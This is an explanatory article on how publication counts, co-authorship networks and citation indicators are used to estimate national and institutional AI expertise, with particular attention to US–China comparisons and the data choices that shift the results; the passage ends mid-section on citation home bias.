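# Measuring where AI expertise sits and how it spreads, from publications and collaboration networks

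## Publications as evidence of expertise

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, their authors and their citations. Analysts use it to estimate which countries, universities and companies have people who know how to do AI research, whom those people work with, and where their knowledge may spread. The data are public and cover most of the world, because nearly every paper lists its authors and their institutions. But a paper documents finished research, and the people who consult these statistics usually want to know what a country or laboratory can build.

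Some of those people work in national security. In *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities*, Horawalavithana, Ayton and colleagues (2023) built a system at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that forecasts which scientists will work together and on which subjects. The US nuclear security agency funded the work with nuclear monitoring and AI competition in mind. The researchers suggest that analysts could use the forecasts to identify scientists in a given country, and that funding agencies could use them to choose projects. Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) compiles an annual AI Index for policymakers, journalists and business leaders. National research evaluations draw on the same kind of data.

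### The record of one paper

A recent example shows what there is to work with. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, describe a system of AI agents that writes working code from the text of a machine-learning paper. The paper's bibliographic record, meaning the entry a database keeps for it, would contain roughly this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Authors | 11 people, in order |
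| Affiliations | Shandong University (five authors); Beijing Institute of Technology, Zhejiang University, Tsinghua University, Alibaba Group, Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Boston University (one each) |
| Date | March 2026 |
| References | More than 30 earlier works |
| Keywords | Automated paper reproduction, AI for Science, AI Scientist |

OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works, has a field for each of these. Its documentation, *Attributes*, also lists fields for the number of distinct countries among the authors, the number of later works that cite the paper, and up to three topics that a classifier assigns, each with a score.

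Even this short record requires judgement. An analyst will count two countries or three, depending on whether they treat Hong Kong as separate from China. Three of the authors have the surname Zhang and two have the surname Wang, and the analyst has to work out which of the many researchers with those names they are. The physicist Mark Newman had the same problem with the biomedical database MEDLINE. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, he counted 1,520,251 authors when he told people apart by surname and all initials, and 1,090,584 when he used surname and first initial. He took these figures as upper and lower bounds on the number of authors.

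A publication record has no field for some things that mattered to the research. Li and colleagues ran their experiments on 64 Nvidia A800 processors and used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the US company Anthropic, to do the coding. The record does not include the hardware, and it reflects the dependence on an American model only through one entry in the reference list.

### From records to counts and networks

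The simplest way to use publication records is to count them by country, institution, year or topic. References provide a second kind of data, since each one links the citing paper to the cited paper. Author lists provide a third, the co-authorship network, in which each node is an author and a link joins two authors who have written at least one paper together. The nodes can also be institutions or countries. The paper by Li and colleagues creates 55 links among its 11 authors, or 21 among its seven institutions.

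A link can also have a weight, a number measuring the strength of the tie. The obvious weight is the number of joint papers, which *Asymmetry of social interactions and its role in link predictability* (2023) uses as its standard. Newman proposed giving less weight to papers with many authors, reasoning that an author with many collaborators on a paper has less time for each. Under his method, a paper with *n* authors adds 1/(*n* − 1) to the weight of the link between each pair of them.

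In a simple example, five authors, A to E, write four papers. A and B write the first; A, B and C write the second; A, C, D and E write the third; and D and E write the fourth.

| Pair | Joint papers | Newman's weight |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2 | 1 + 1/2 = 1.50 |
| D–E | 2 | 1/3 + 1 = 1.33 |
| A–C | 2 | 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83 |
| B–C | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| A–D, A–E, C–D, C–E | 1 each | 1/3 = 0.33 each |

B is linked to D and E only through A or C. A has as many joint papers with C as with B, but A's tie to B is nearly twice as strong by Newman's weight because A and B wrote one paper with no other coauthors. An author's weights add up to the number of papers that author wrote with others (three for A), so a single huge collaboration can't outweigh the rest, as it easily does without such a correction. In Newman's data for 1995 to 1999, the average high-energy physicist had 173 collaborators and the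 average computer scientist fewer than four.

### Where the records come from

| Source | What it covers |
|---|---|
| OpenAlex | Free; more than 320 million works in all fields, including preprints, datasets and dissertations |
| Web of Science | Subscription; selected journals and conference proceedings across the sciences, with their references |
| Scopus | Subscription; a similar multidisciplinary selection, with its own profiles of institutions |
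| Dimensions | Commercial, with a free version; publications linked to grants, patents, clinical trials and policy documents |
| OpenReview | The website through which major machine-learning conferences handle submissions; papers, and for some conferences public reviews and rejected submissions |
| ACL Anthology | Free archive of computational linguistics papers, going back to 1965 |

OpenAlex grew out of a discontinued Microsoft catalogue and now draws on publishers' registrations and many repositories. According to its *Works Overview*, OpenAlex avoids counting a preprint and its journal version twice by merging copies that share an identifier and otherwise matching them on title and authors.

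For African research, *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) found that OpenAlex had the widest coverage but by far the weakest reference data, while 95% of publications in Web of Science and 89% in Scopus included references. Yet *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) found that the three databases had comparable reference coverage for 16.8 million recent publications that they all hold. This is probably because most of OpenAlex's gaps are in works that the other two leave out.

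Errors in affiliations matter more here, since the country comes from the affiliation. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found that OpenAlex covered the publications well but assigned them to institutions less precisely than Scopus did. Missing affiliation data explained part of the difference. Another part arose because the two databases draw the boundaries of an institution differently, so a hospital or a shared research centre can add to a university's total in one and not in the other.

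AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and conference archives often need extra processing before anyone can count what is in them. Horawalavithana and colleagues used software to extract names and addresses from the PDFs of about 19,000 papers from three machine-learning conferences, then merged duplicate people and institutions by hand. When they could not determine the country, they entered "Other".

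### From a paper to a national capability

People discussing these numbers often confuse four ideas. Research output is papers and the citations to them, which the databases measure directly. Expertise is people's knowledge and skill. Capability is what an organisation or country can build or do, and it requires expertise, computing power, data, money and organisation. Competitive strength is capability relative to rivals, together with success in turning that capability into products, revenue or military power.

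Output, expertise and capability can easily differ. A company that stops publishing has no new output but still has its experts. A university group may know how to train a large model but have no chips to train it on. At the national level, China leads in AI publications and citations while the United States produces more notable models, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). Horawalavithana and colleagues use "capability" to mean a topic keyword such as "reinforcement learning", and their data link a scientist to it when the scientist publishes on it, so they are measuring output in the terms above.

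Getting from one paper to a claim about a country takes several steps, each with its own condition.

1. *From research to record.* The researchers must have published the work, and the database must have indexed it.
2. *From record to people and places.* The names must point to the right individuals, and the affiliations to where they actually work.
3. *From authorship to expertise.* The result must hold up, and the people on the author list must have the skill that produced it. Pepe (2011), in *The relationship between acquaintanceship and coauthorship in scientific collaboration networks*, notes that for papers with hundreds of authors it is virtually impossible to tell who contributed what.
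4. *From the date of the paper to the present.* An affiliation is a fact about the time of writing. The authors must still be there, and their skill must still be current.
5. *From individuals to a country.* The experts must be available for the task and able to work on it together. Ten specialists in ten universities are not a team.
6. *From expertise to capability.* The computing power, data, money and organisation must be in place. For Li and colleagues that included access to a foreign company's model.

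Publications make a country look weaker in AI than it is when it keeps research secret, and stronger when its authors have since left or it lacks chips. A ranking can contain both kinds of error, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Tacit knowledge

Another complication in the third step is that researchers know more than they write down. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people use but haven't put into words, and sometimes can't. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and the sociologist Harry Collins provided the best-known case.

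Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed the spread of a new gas laser from a Canadian defence laboratory to seven laboratories in Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried and much had been published by then. One scientist at the Canadian laboratory told him that an article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Four of the 12 transfers of knowledge he mapped involved a person moving long term.

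Decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained one thing the articles left out. A builder working from the circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, but this made the lead to the top electrode too long and its inductance too high, so the laser failed. Anyone who had seen a working model built a frame to hold the capacitor up near that electrode. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) also describes Russian measurements on sapphire that Western scientists repeated only after about 20 years, and attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

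The laser study also contains a small test of bibliometrics. Collins found his seven laboratories by asking each one who else was building the laser. A search for papers citing the original articles found only one of the seven. The search came about 18 months after the first news of the laser, and some of the laboratories published later. But an analyst worried about the spread of a technology would be looking at that early stage. The Canadians had run their first laser two years before announcing it, while the work was still classified.

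If skill passes between people who work side by side, a joint paper is better evidence of this than a citation is. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues in economic terms that tacit knowledge is embodied in the expert, so others acquire it by producing something with the expert. Co-authors have at least produced a paper together, but this is still indirect evidence. The contacts that spread the laser were mostly visits and phone calls, which leave no author list. Pepe compared co-authorship with acquaintance at a research centre in California, where he surveyed authors about which colleagues they had met and would greet. The centre's papers gave 1,747 co-author links, and the survey gave 4,805 acquaintance links, although only about half the authors responded. Even if every pair of co-authors knew each other, nearly two-thirds of the acquainted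 pairs had no joint paper.

Unlike laser-builders, AI researchers can release their code, which others can copy exactly. Written descriptions also seem to convey more in AI than in laser-building. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), 63.5% of the attempts succeeded, a higher rate than any laser-builder achieved from journal articles. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. The authors' help probably explains some of that gap, but authors who knew their results were sound may also have been more willing to reply.

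AI agents can now recover part of what papers omit. Li and colleagues, adapting a later scheme of Collins's, divide the omissions into three kinds: details that authors skip because related papers cover them, know-how that comes only from running the code and watching it fail, and conventions that a whole research community shares. Their system looks for the skipped details in the code of cited papers, the know-how in its own trial runs, and the conventions in patterns across many implementations. On 40 recent papers, its results differed from those of the official code by 10% on average, against 35% for the best earlier system. Removing the trial runs worsened its results the most. However, they count as tacit only decisions that an agent can eventually recover from papers, code and test runs, which excludes knowledge that exists only in people's heads.

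*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports lower figures on a broader sample of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models, and the best rate for papers without code was 15%. Much of the failure had little to do with tacit knowledge, since the agents failed on most papers even when given all three, and typically stopped with most of their computing budget unused. The agents were also much weaker than the strongest models available in 2026, so the rates are better read as a lower bound. No task needed more than 96 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, so the results don't show how much of the skill of training a frontier model, on many thousands of such chips, anyone could learn by reading.

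## Counting AI papers by country

China produced 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, puts the figure at nearly 36% for 2025. Both used OpenAlex, and Chinese output did not double in a year. Most of the gap comes from choices that any calculation of national shares requires: which papers count as AI, how to divide credit for papers with authors from several countries, and how to treat papers whose authors have no recorded country.

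### What counts as an AI paper

One way to count AI papers is to take them from a list of AI conferences. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, collected 106,622 papers published at 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. Few people would dispute that those papers are about AI, but the method misses most AI papers, since Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 for 2024 alone. National counts usually include a broader set. To find these papers, analysts search titles and abstracts for keywords, use the subject codes that a database attaches to each record, or run a classifier, a program that predicts from the text whether a paper is about AI.

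Stanford HAI uses the CSO Classifier, which matches data such as a paper's title and abstract to a map of 15,000 computer science topics and the relations between them. The classifier first looks for the exact names of topics. It then finds related topics with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. Finally, it drops topics that don't fit with the rest and adds the broader areas that contain the remaining ones, so a paper on convolutional networks can be classed under machine learning without using that phrase. For the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), Stanford HAI ran the classifier only on papers that OpenAlex had already labelled as computer science, which probably leaves out some papers from other fields that use AI.

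The best test of how much the choice of method matters is *Identifying AI Research* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham applied four methods to the same 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards. The first was a keyword search with 104 English and 35 Chinese terms. The second used subject codes from Microsoft's old catalogue. The third was a classifier trained on papers from the preprint server arXiv, where authors tag their work by subject and volunteer editors check the tags. The fourth grouped papers that cite one another and counted a whole group as AI if most of its papers looked like AI.

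| Method | AI papers found | With a Chinese affiliation | With a US affiliation | Share of top-conference papers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.49 million | 44% | 13% | 50% |
| Subject codes | 2.72 million | 41% | 13% | 44% |
| Trained classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 14% | 81% |
| Citation groups | 1.73 million | 35% | 13% | 76% |

Together, the four methods selected five million papers, but all four agreed on only about 595,000 of them. The American share is nearly the same under every method, while China's varies by nine percentage points. Language is a likely reason. The methods that give China a higher share also find more papers with Chinese text, ranging from 26% of the keyword results to 16% of the citation groups. The classifier can read only English.

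The last column comes from a separate check on 88,305 papers from leading AI conferences, all of which a good method should recognise. CSET's own keywords missed half of them. The classifier did best, but it had an advantage because many of these papers were in its training data.

How a count treats applied work can change which country comes first. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts English-language AI papers from 2019 to 2024 and finds Chinese authors on 25% of them and US authors on 14%. About a tenth of these papers concern medicine, and among those the United States leads China by 21% to 15%, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. A definition of AI that includes more medical papers will therefore raise the US share relative to China's, while one limited to computer science will lower it. Murdick, Dunham and Melot, in *AI Definitions Affect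 Policymaking*, found that the results of a simple model of national competition in AI were similarly sensitive to the definition used.

### Dividing the credit

If two authors at US universities and one at a Chinese university write a paper, full counting gives each country one whole credit, however many authors it has. Fractional counting splits a single credit, either among the authors (two-thirds to the United States and one-third to China) or equally among the countries (half each). Stanford HAI uses full counting, while in Hung's data the credit is split among authors.

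Now suppose that the author in China also has a post at a US university.

| Rule | US credit | Chinese credit |
|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 |
| By author, splitting the third author's share between the two posts | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| By author, using only the first affiliation, if that is Chinese | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| By author, using only the first affiliation, if that is American | 1 | 0 |
| By country | 1/2 | 1/2 |

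Under the first-affiliation rule, an author with two addresses, one of them in China, counts toward China only if the author lists the Chinese address first. Kim, Hong and Jung (2019) used this rule to study nuclear fusion research in *Measuring national capability over big science's multidisciplinarity*. Hung's data have no fixed rule for authors with two addresses. The result depends on how OpenAlex recorded each paper, which may not be consistent.

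The choice between full and fractional counting matters most for countries that collaborate a lot. Suppose that of 100 papers, 60 have only Chinese authors, 20 have only US authors, and 20 have equal numbers of both. Full counting gives China 80 credits and the United States 40, a ratio of 2 to 1. Fractional counting gives them 70 and 30, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The United States loses a larger share of its credits because half of its papers are joint, compared with a quarter of China's. Highly cited AI papers show a similar pattern. In 2021, US-Chinese collaborations made up 28% of those with a US affiliation and about 17% of those with a Chinese one, according to CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*.

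A country's share can be calculated out of all papers or all credits. In the example, China's 80 credits equal 80% of the 100 papers but 67% of the 120 credits. ETO reports shares of papers, so its national figures can add up to more than 100%. The 2026 AI Index uses full counting, but its shares add up to 100%, so it apparently divides by credits.

Kim and colleagues prefer fractional counting because full counting can overstate the contribution of countries that join many international projects. CSET prefers full counting because nobody can observe how much each co-author contributed, so an equal split is a guess. Fractional counting is better for measuring how much of the world's research effort a country supplies, while full counting is better for checking whether a country has people who have worked on a technique at all, since it gives full weight to even one author on a large foreign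 team.

Studies usually differ in several choices at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one affects the results. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that China published more highly cited machine-learning papers than the United States and about as many in natural language processing. When CSET ran a similar analysis, the United States led in both fields, but CSET had used a different database, way of finding papers, counting rule and baseline for "highly cited".

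### Papers without a country

OpenAlex determines a paper's country from its authors' institutions, so if it cannot identify an institution, it cannot assign a country. According to Stanford HAI, this happens when a paper omits its authors' institutions or writes them in an unusual form, when a group is listed as the author, or when an author has published too little for OpenAlex to infer where they work.

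How often affiliations are missing depends heavily on the kind of paper. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) reports that in each year from 2000 to 2005, between 60% and 64% of OpenAlex works had no country for any author. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, cites an estimate that over 60% of all records lack some or all of their institutional information. For AI papers, Hung puts the share with known affiliations at about 51%. But *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) found an institution for all but 2.8% of first authors in about two million recent papers from the biomedical archive PubMed Central.

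Researchers who share a name cause another kind of error. OpenAlex tells authors apart by their names, co-authors, institutions, topics, citations and, where available, ORCID numbers (personal identifiers for researchers). The review found that duplicate profiles are common, as are profiles listing dozens of institutions, many of which the person never worked at. These mistakes can assign a paper to the wrong country, because the affiliations that Stanford HAI uses sometimes come from the author's most recent publications rather than the paper itself. If OpenAlex confuses a researcher in Wuhan with a namesake in Singapore, a paper that lists no address may count for Singapore. Even a correct profile can mislead if the author has since moved abroad. According to its *Documentation*, ETO avoids this by using only the institution listed on the paper, so an article written at the University of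 Texas still counts as American after its author moves to Tokyo.

### Reading the AI Index

Stanford HAI includes papers without a country in its total, under a category called "unknown", which is the largest category for 2024 at 39.3%. Dividing a country's percentage by the percentage left after removing this category gives its share of the credits that have a known country. For China in 2024, that share is 17.76 / (100 − 39.25) = 29.2%.

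| | 2023, as published in the 2025 edition | 2023, known countries only | 2024, as published in the 2026 edition | 2024, known countries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 29.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% |
| United States | 9.2% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% |
| India | 9.2% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| Europe | 15.2% | 19.2% | 11.1% | 18.2% |
| Rest of the world | 22.5% | 28.4% | 17.1% | 28.1% |
| Unknown | 20.7% | – | 39.3% | – |

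Press reports still repeat the 23.2% figure for China, which comes from the 2025 edition and describes 2023. The newer figure is 17.8%, but China's share of papers with a known country did not change. Its overall share fell because the unknown category nearly doubled, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in data coverage. Other figures in the two editions also suggest that the database changed. The share of AI papers from universities fell from 84.9% to 68.1%, and the share from government institutions rose from 4.9% to 12.4%. These differences are far too large to be real changes over one year.

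The recomputed shares are correct for all AI papers only if affiliations are missing at random, meaning that a Chinese paper is as likely to lack a country as an American or Indian one. This is doubtful. Papers of unknown country made up 20.7% of the total in 2023 but received only 7.5% of the citations, so they are not a random sample. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* found that OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers than Scopus, and that the gap varied widely by field, publisher and journal. Countries differ in where their researchers publish, so such gaps will affect some countries more than others.

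It is harder to say which countries' counts lose the most papers to missing data. In CSET's collection, 35% of arXiv preprints had no known country, compared with 13% of papers at top AI conferences. US institutions appeared on 25% of the preprints and Chinese ones on 9%, so missing data on preprints probably hide more American work than Chinese. Missing data on Chinese-language journals have the opposite effect. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, found that OpenAlex's records of articles in these journals often lack affiliations.

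Still, the unknown papers would have to be very unusual to overturn China's lead. If the two countries' positions were reversed among these papers, with the United States on 29% and China on 12%, China would still lead overall, by 22.5% to 18.8%. For the United States to draw level, its share of the unknown papers would have to exceed China's by about 27 percentage points. But a difference of less than one point among the unknown papers would reverse India's narrow lead over the United States.

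### Papers in Chinese

The AI Index now covers only English-language publications. Stanford HAI's *2024 AI Index Report* (2024) used data from CSET and counted papers in both English and Chinese, but Stanford HAI switched to OpenAlex a year later. Combining figures from before and after the switch into one trend would mix two databases, two ways of identifying AI and two rules about language.

CSET's coverage has also narrowed. *Counting AI Research* describes how the centre added CNKI, a major database of Chinese-language research, to its mostly English sources. ETO now says that Chinese policies have made such data difficult to obtain, and it restricts its AI counts to papers with an English title or abstract. The widely used charts in Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) use CSET's data, so they have the same limit.

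The missing Chinese-language literature is large. Zhang and colleagues cite a count of about 997,300 articles in China's Chinese-language natural science journals in 2023, compared with roughly 728,700 by Chinese researchers in the journals of the Science Citation Index, part of Web of Science. They also checked OpenAlex against a list of 1,987 core Chinese journals and found that it contained 37% of the journals and only 24% of the articles those journals had published. More than 94% of the articles it did have came from the Microsoft catalogue that preceded it, and it covers recent years poorly. OpenAlex also labels most Chinese-language articles as English, so an English-only count that relies on its language labels could include some of them.

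English-only counts therefore understate how much AI research China publishes, but they probably understate its leading research by much less. Of the top-conference papers that CSET collected, 96% were in English, and a quarter had an author at a Chinese institution. A Chinese-language journal article may be good evidence that a provincial university or state company has people working with AI, which helps in estimating how widely expertise has spread. It is weaker evidence of who can do research at the frontier.

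### Why the estimates differ

Hung's 36% should be compared with the recomputed 29%, because his shares cover only papers with a known affiliation. Using the recomputed figure removes more than half of the original gap. Several differences could explain the remaining seven points. Fractional counting raises China's share for the reason given above. Hung's data come from the OECD's AI observatory and include papers that OpenAlex tags as AI or machine learning, while Stanford HAI uses its own classifier. His figure is also for a year later, and he describes it as provisional because OpenAlex had not yet indexed all of 2025. No published calculation changes these factors one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown.

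Digital Science, the company behind the Dimensions database, found that China's AI research output in 2024 equalled that of the United States, Britain and the European Union combined (Ellis, 2025, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*). The company counted only 60,000 AI papers that year, less than a quarter of Stanford HAI's total, so it must have used a much narrower definition or a smaller set of publications. But the national pattern is almost the same in the AI Index for 2024, where the United States and Europe together have 18.3% and China has 17.8%.

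Digital Science's earlier analysis, *Research on artificial intelligence*, is the exception in putting the United States ahead of China. It gives the United States about 772,000 papers between 2014 and 2023, or 30% of the world total, and China about 465,000, or 18%. These figures imply about 2.6 million papers worldwide over the decade. The company's later method would have found at most 600,000, even at the 2024 rate of 60,000 a year. The earlier analysis counted fields as far from the centre of AI as computational mathematics and covered years when China published less. These differences probably explain much of the US lead, though 30% is more than twice the US share in any of the other counts.

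### Comparisons that survive a change of method

China leads the United States in the number of recent AI papers in OpenAlex, in CSET's collection and in the later Dimensions figures, under both counting rules, and with or without papers in Chinese. The size of the lead is less certain. The ratio of Chinese to American papers is 1.8 in ETO's data, 2.4 in the 2026 AI Index, and 3.4 when CSET searches by keyword in both languages. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* uses OpenAlex's subject code for AI and gets a ratio of about two for 2025. China does not lead in every part of the field, as the medical papers show, and in research on autonomous systems the two countries are almost level, at 19% and 18%.

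Large differences in growth are also fairly reliable when they come from a single source. In ETO's data, annual output rose by 119% in China, 35% in the United States and 212% in India between 2019 and 2024. Coverage would have to change a lot for one country and not the others to produce gaps like these.

The ranking of countries with similar totals is unreliable. India is just ahead of the United States in the AI Index for 2024, while the United States leads India by 14% to 10% in ETO's data for 2019 to 2024. Percentage shares are the least reliable figures, since China's can be 18%, 25%, 29%, 36% or 44% depending on the method and the period. A ratio between two countries is more reliable than either country's share, because the number of papers with no known country cancels out. The ratio can still be wrong if one country's papers lack affiliations more often than the other's.

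## Citations as a measure of influence

Counting papers gives the same weight to a paper that thousands of researchers have used and one that nobody has read, so analysts also count citations. China leads the United States on some citation measures and trails it on others. The comparison also depends on how much credit a country should get when its researchers cite one another.

### Three indicators

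A country's citation share is the fraction of all citations that go to its papers. Normalised citation impact compares each paper with others from the same field and year. *Field normalization of scientometric indicators* (Waltman and van Eck, 2018) defines a paper's score as its citations divided by the average for those papers, so a score of 2 means twice the average. A country's score is usually the mean of its papers' scores. A top-percentile share is the proportion of a country's papers that rank among, say, the most-cited 10% in their field and year.

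Suppose a field has 20 papers from one year, ten each from countries A and B. A's papers have 200, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 citations, and B's have 30, 25, 20, 15, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3. The average for all 20 is 17.

| Indicator | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation share | Country's citations / all citations | 220/340 = 65% | 120/340 = 35% |
| Normalised impact | Mean of (paper's citations / field average) | 22/17 = 1.29 | 12/17 = 0.71 |
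| Share of papers in the top 25% | Country's papers in the top 25% / all its papers | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |

A single paper with 200 citations gives A its larger citation share and higher normalised impact, but B has more well-cited papers. If the cut-off were the top 5%, A would lead on all three indicators, because only that 200-citation paper would qualify.

Citations are also spread very unevenly across AI papers. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) compared seven AI conferences and found that NeurIPS, one of the largest, was often among the most unequal, with citations concentrated on a few papers. Using percentiles limits how much those few papers affect a measure. But many papers have the same number of citations, so there may be no cut-off that separates exactly the top 10%, as *A field- and time-normalized Bayesian approach* (2024) describes.

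### What raw counts favour

Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and citation habits differ between fields. Waltman's *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes that a biochemistry paper with 25 citations has not necessarily had more impact than a mathematics paper with ten. If the average were 20 citations in biochemistry and five in mathematics, dividing by those averages would give normalised scores of 1.25 and 2.

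Growth raises a field's average citations per paper, but size alone does not necessarily do so, because a large field's citations are spread over more papers. If 1,000 papers appear one year and 2,000 the next, and each new paper cites 20 of the earlier ones, the earlier papers average 40 citations, compared with 20 if the field had not grown. Size matters more for the most-cited papers, since a paper in a large field can collect thousands of citations, more than any paper in a small field could get. Large countries have more papers for others to cite, and more researchers at home who may cite them.

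Normalising citation counts corrects for a paper's age and field, but the analyst has to decide how broadly to define a field. Waltman and van Eck point out that any field can be split into subfields with different citation rates, and that repeated splitting eventually leaves nothing to measure. They describe choosing the level of division as a normative decision.

The choice of comparison group matters a great deal for AI. The publisher Elsevier found that 26.7% of British AI papers from 2015 to 2024 were among the world's 10% most cited, according to Times Higher Education's *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged* (2026). Since 18.2% of all AI papers were in that top 10%, the comparison group must include other subjects with fewer citations. The British figure is 2.7 times the expected rate for the whole group, but only about 1.5 times the average for AI papers.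 It is also a share of British papers, not of the world's most highly cited AI research, although an Elsevier vice-president told the magazine that Britain represented "over a quarter" of the latter. Britain published about 5% of AI papers, so its share of the highly cited ones was probably between 7% and 9%.

Citation scores from different databases are not interchangeable. OpenAlex's *Citations* explains that the database includes many uncited works, which lower the average. A paper with some citations therefore gets a higher score than it would in a more selective database.

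### Results from the AI Index

Chinese papers accounted for 20.6% of AI citations in 2024, European papers for 19.5% and American papers for 12.6%, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. China's share of citations was only slightly above its 17.8% share of papers, while Europe's and the United States' were each more than 1.7 times their share of papers. If the two sets of figures cover the same papers, the average American paper was cited about 1.5 times as often as the average Chinese one.

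Other sources give China a much larger share. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* reports that Digital Science put it above 40% for 2024. In top journals alone, the United States had 42.9% of AI citations that year and China had 40.2%, according to Nature Index data in Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running*. Both sources cover a narrower set of papers than the AI Index, whose total also includes papers with no known country.

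Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, a tiny fraction of the total.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |
| Sum for the ten places charted | 144 | 128 | 119 | 155 |

The sums exceed 100 because Stanford HAI uses full counting, so an international paper adds to several totals. The jump in 2024 suggests that more of that year's top papers were international. China appeared on seven more papers than in 2023, but its share of the ten places' combined total fell from 29% to 26%. The American share fell from 42% to 30%. Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. Including those in China's total would give between 41 and 56 papers, depending on how many have authors in both places, and could put China ahead of the United States.

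The 2024 list is the least settled, because its papers have had the least time to collect citations. By the end of 2025, a paper from January 2024 had been out for almost two years and one from December for about one. With papers this new, a few citations can decide which ones make the list. Maastricht University Library's *Normalized citation indicators* advises that even normalised averages become stable only two years after publication. OpenAlex counts citations in the year of publication and the following three, so it will keep counting them for 2024 papers until the end of 2027.

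China caught up with the United States later in the more selective groups of papers. According to CSET, it overtook the United States in 2016 in the most-cited 10% of AI papers. In an earlier CSET study, which identified AI papers differently, the two countries drew level in the top 5% only in 2019. The United States still led in the 100 most-cited papers in 2024. Differences in method may explain part of this pattern, but a claim that China has "caught up" in highly cited research needs to specify the threshold.

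### Do citations show quality?

Citations are imperfect evidence of quality because they rely on three assumptions, none of which holds fully: researchers cite the work that helped them, work that helps many people is good, and equally good papers attract equal numbers of citations wherever they come from.

Researchers cite papers for many reasons. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) sorted 134,127 citations in computational linguistics by function. Journal articles had the highest proportion of background citations, which place a paper in the existing literature, while conference papers gave more space to comparisons with other methods. A comparison is better evidence of influence than a background mention because it suggests that other researchers feel they have to beat the cited method. Citations from an author's own country may be less informative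 still. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, report that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on related topics.

Useful work does not always demonstrate the expertise an analyst is looking for. Review articles tend to attract many more citations than ordinary research articles, yet summarising a field takes different skills from training a model. Researchers also cite papers that later turn out to be unsound. The Stanford scientist John Ioannidis has proposed a ranking that penalises retracted papers and self-citation, which would lower Chinese universities considerably, according to Times Higher Education's *China ‘marked down’ in scholar’s retraction-adjusted rankings* (2026). Citation counts also omit work that companies don't publish, which may be one reason the number of industry papers in the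 top 100 fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024.

Equally good papers also differ in how much attention they get. *Beyond Content* (2025) attributes part of the difference in citations at top AI conferences to authors' positions in the co-authorship network. Nationality seems to matter too. Using raw citation data, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022) found in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* that American researchers in chemistry cited Chinese papers half as often as papers from other countries.

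### Home bias in citations to Chinese science

Home bias is the tendency of authors to cite work from their own country more than its quality or volume would predict. Critics of Chinese citation totals often start with the share of citations that are domestic. Caixin Global's *Chinese Researchers More Likely to Cite Each Other Compared With Global Peers* (2024) reports a finding by Japan's science policy institute that 62% of citations to China's most-cited 10% of papers came from China. In AI, CSET's earlier study found that highly cited Chinese papers received 65% of their citations from China. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that at least half the citations to Chinese AI research were domestic, compared with less than half for American research.

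A country may have a high share of home citations simply because it publishes many papers. If Chinese researchers wrote 60% of the world's papers and everyone chose references at random, 60% of the citations to any country's work, including China's, would come from China. Qiu and colleagues therefore subtract a country's share of the world's papers from its share of home citations. They used 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading journals across 20 fields, and 202 million citations to them. In the table, the shares of world papers are calculated from their other two figures, and the last column divides the two shares instead of subtracting them.

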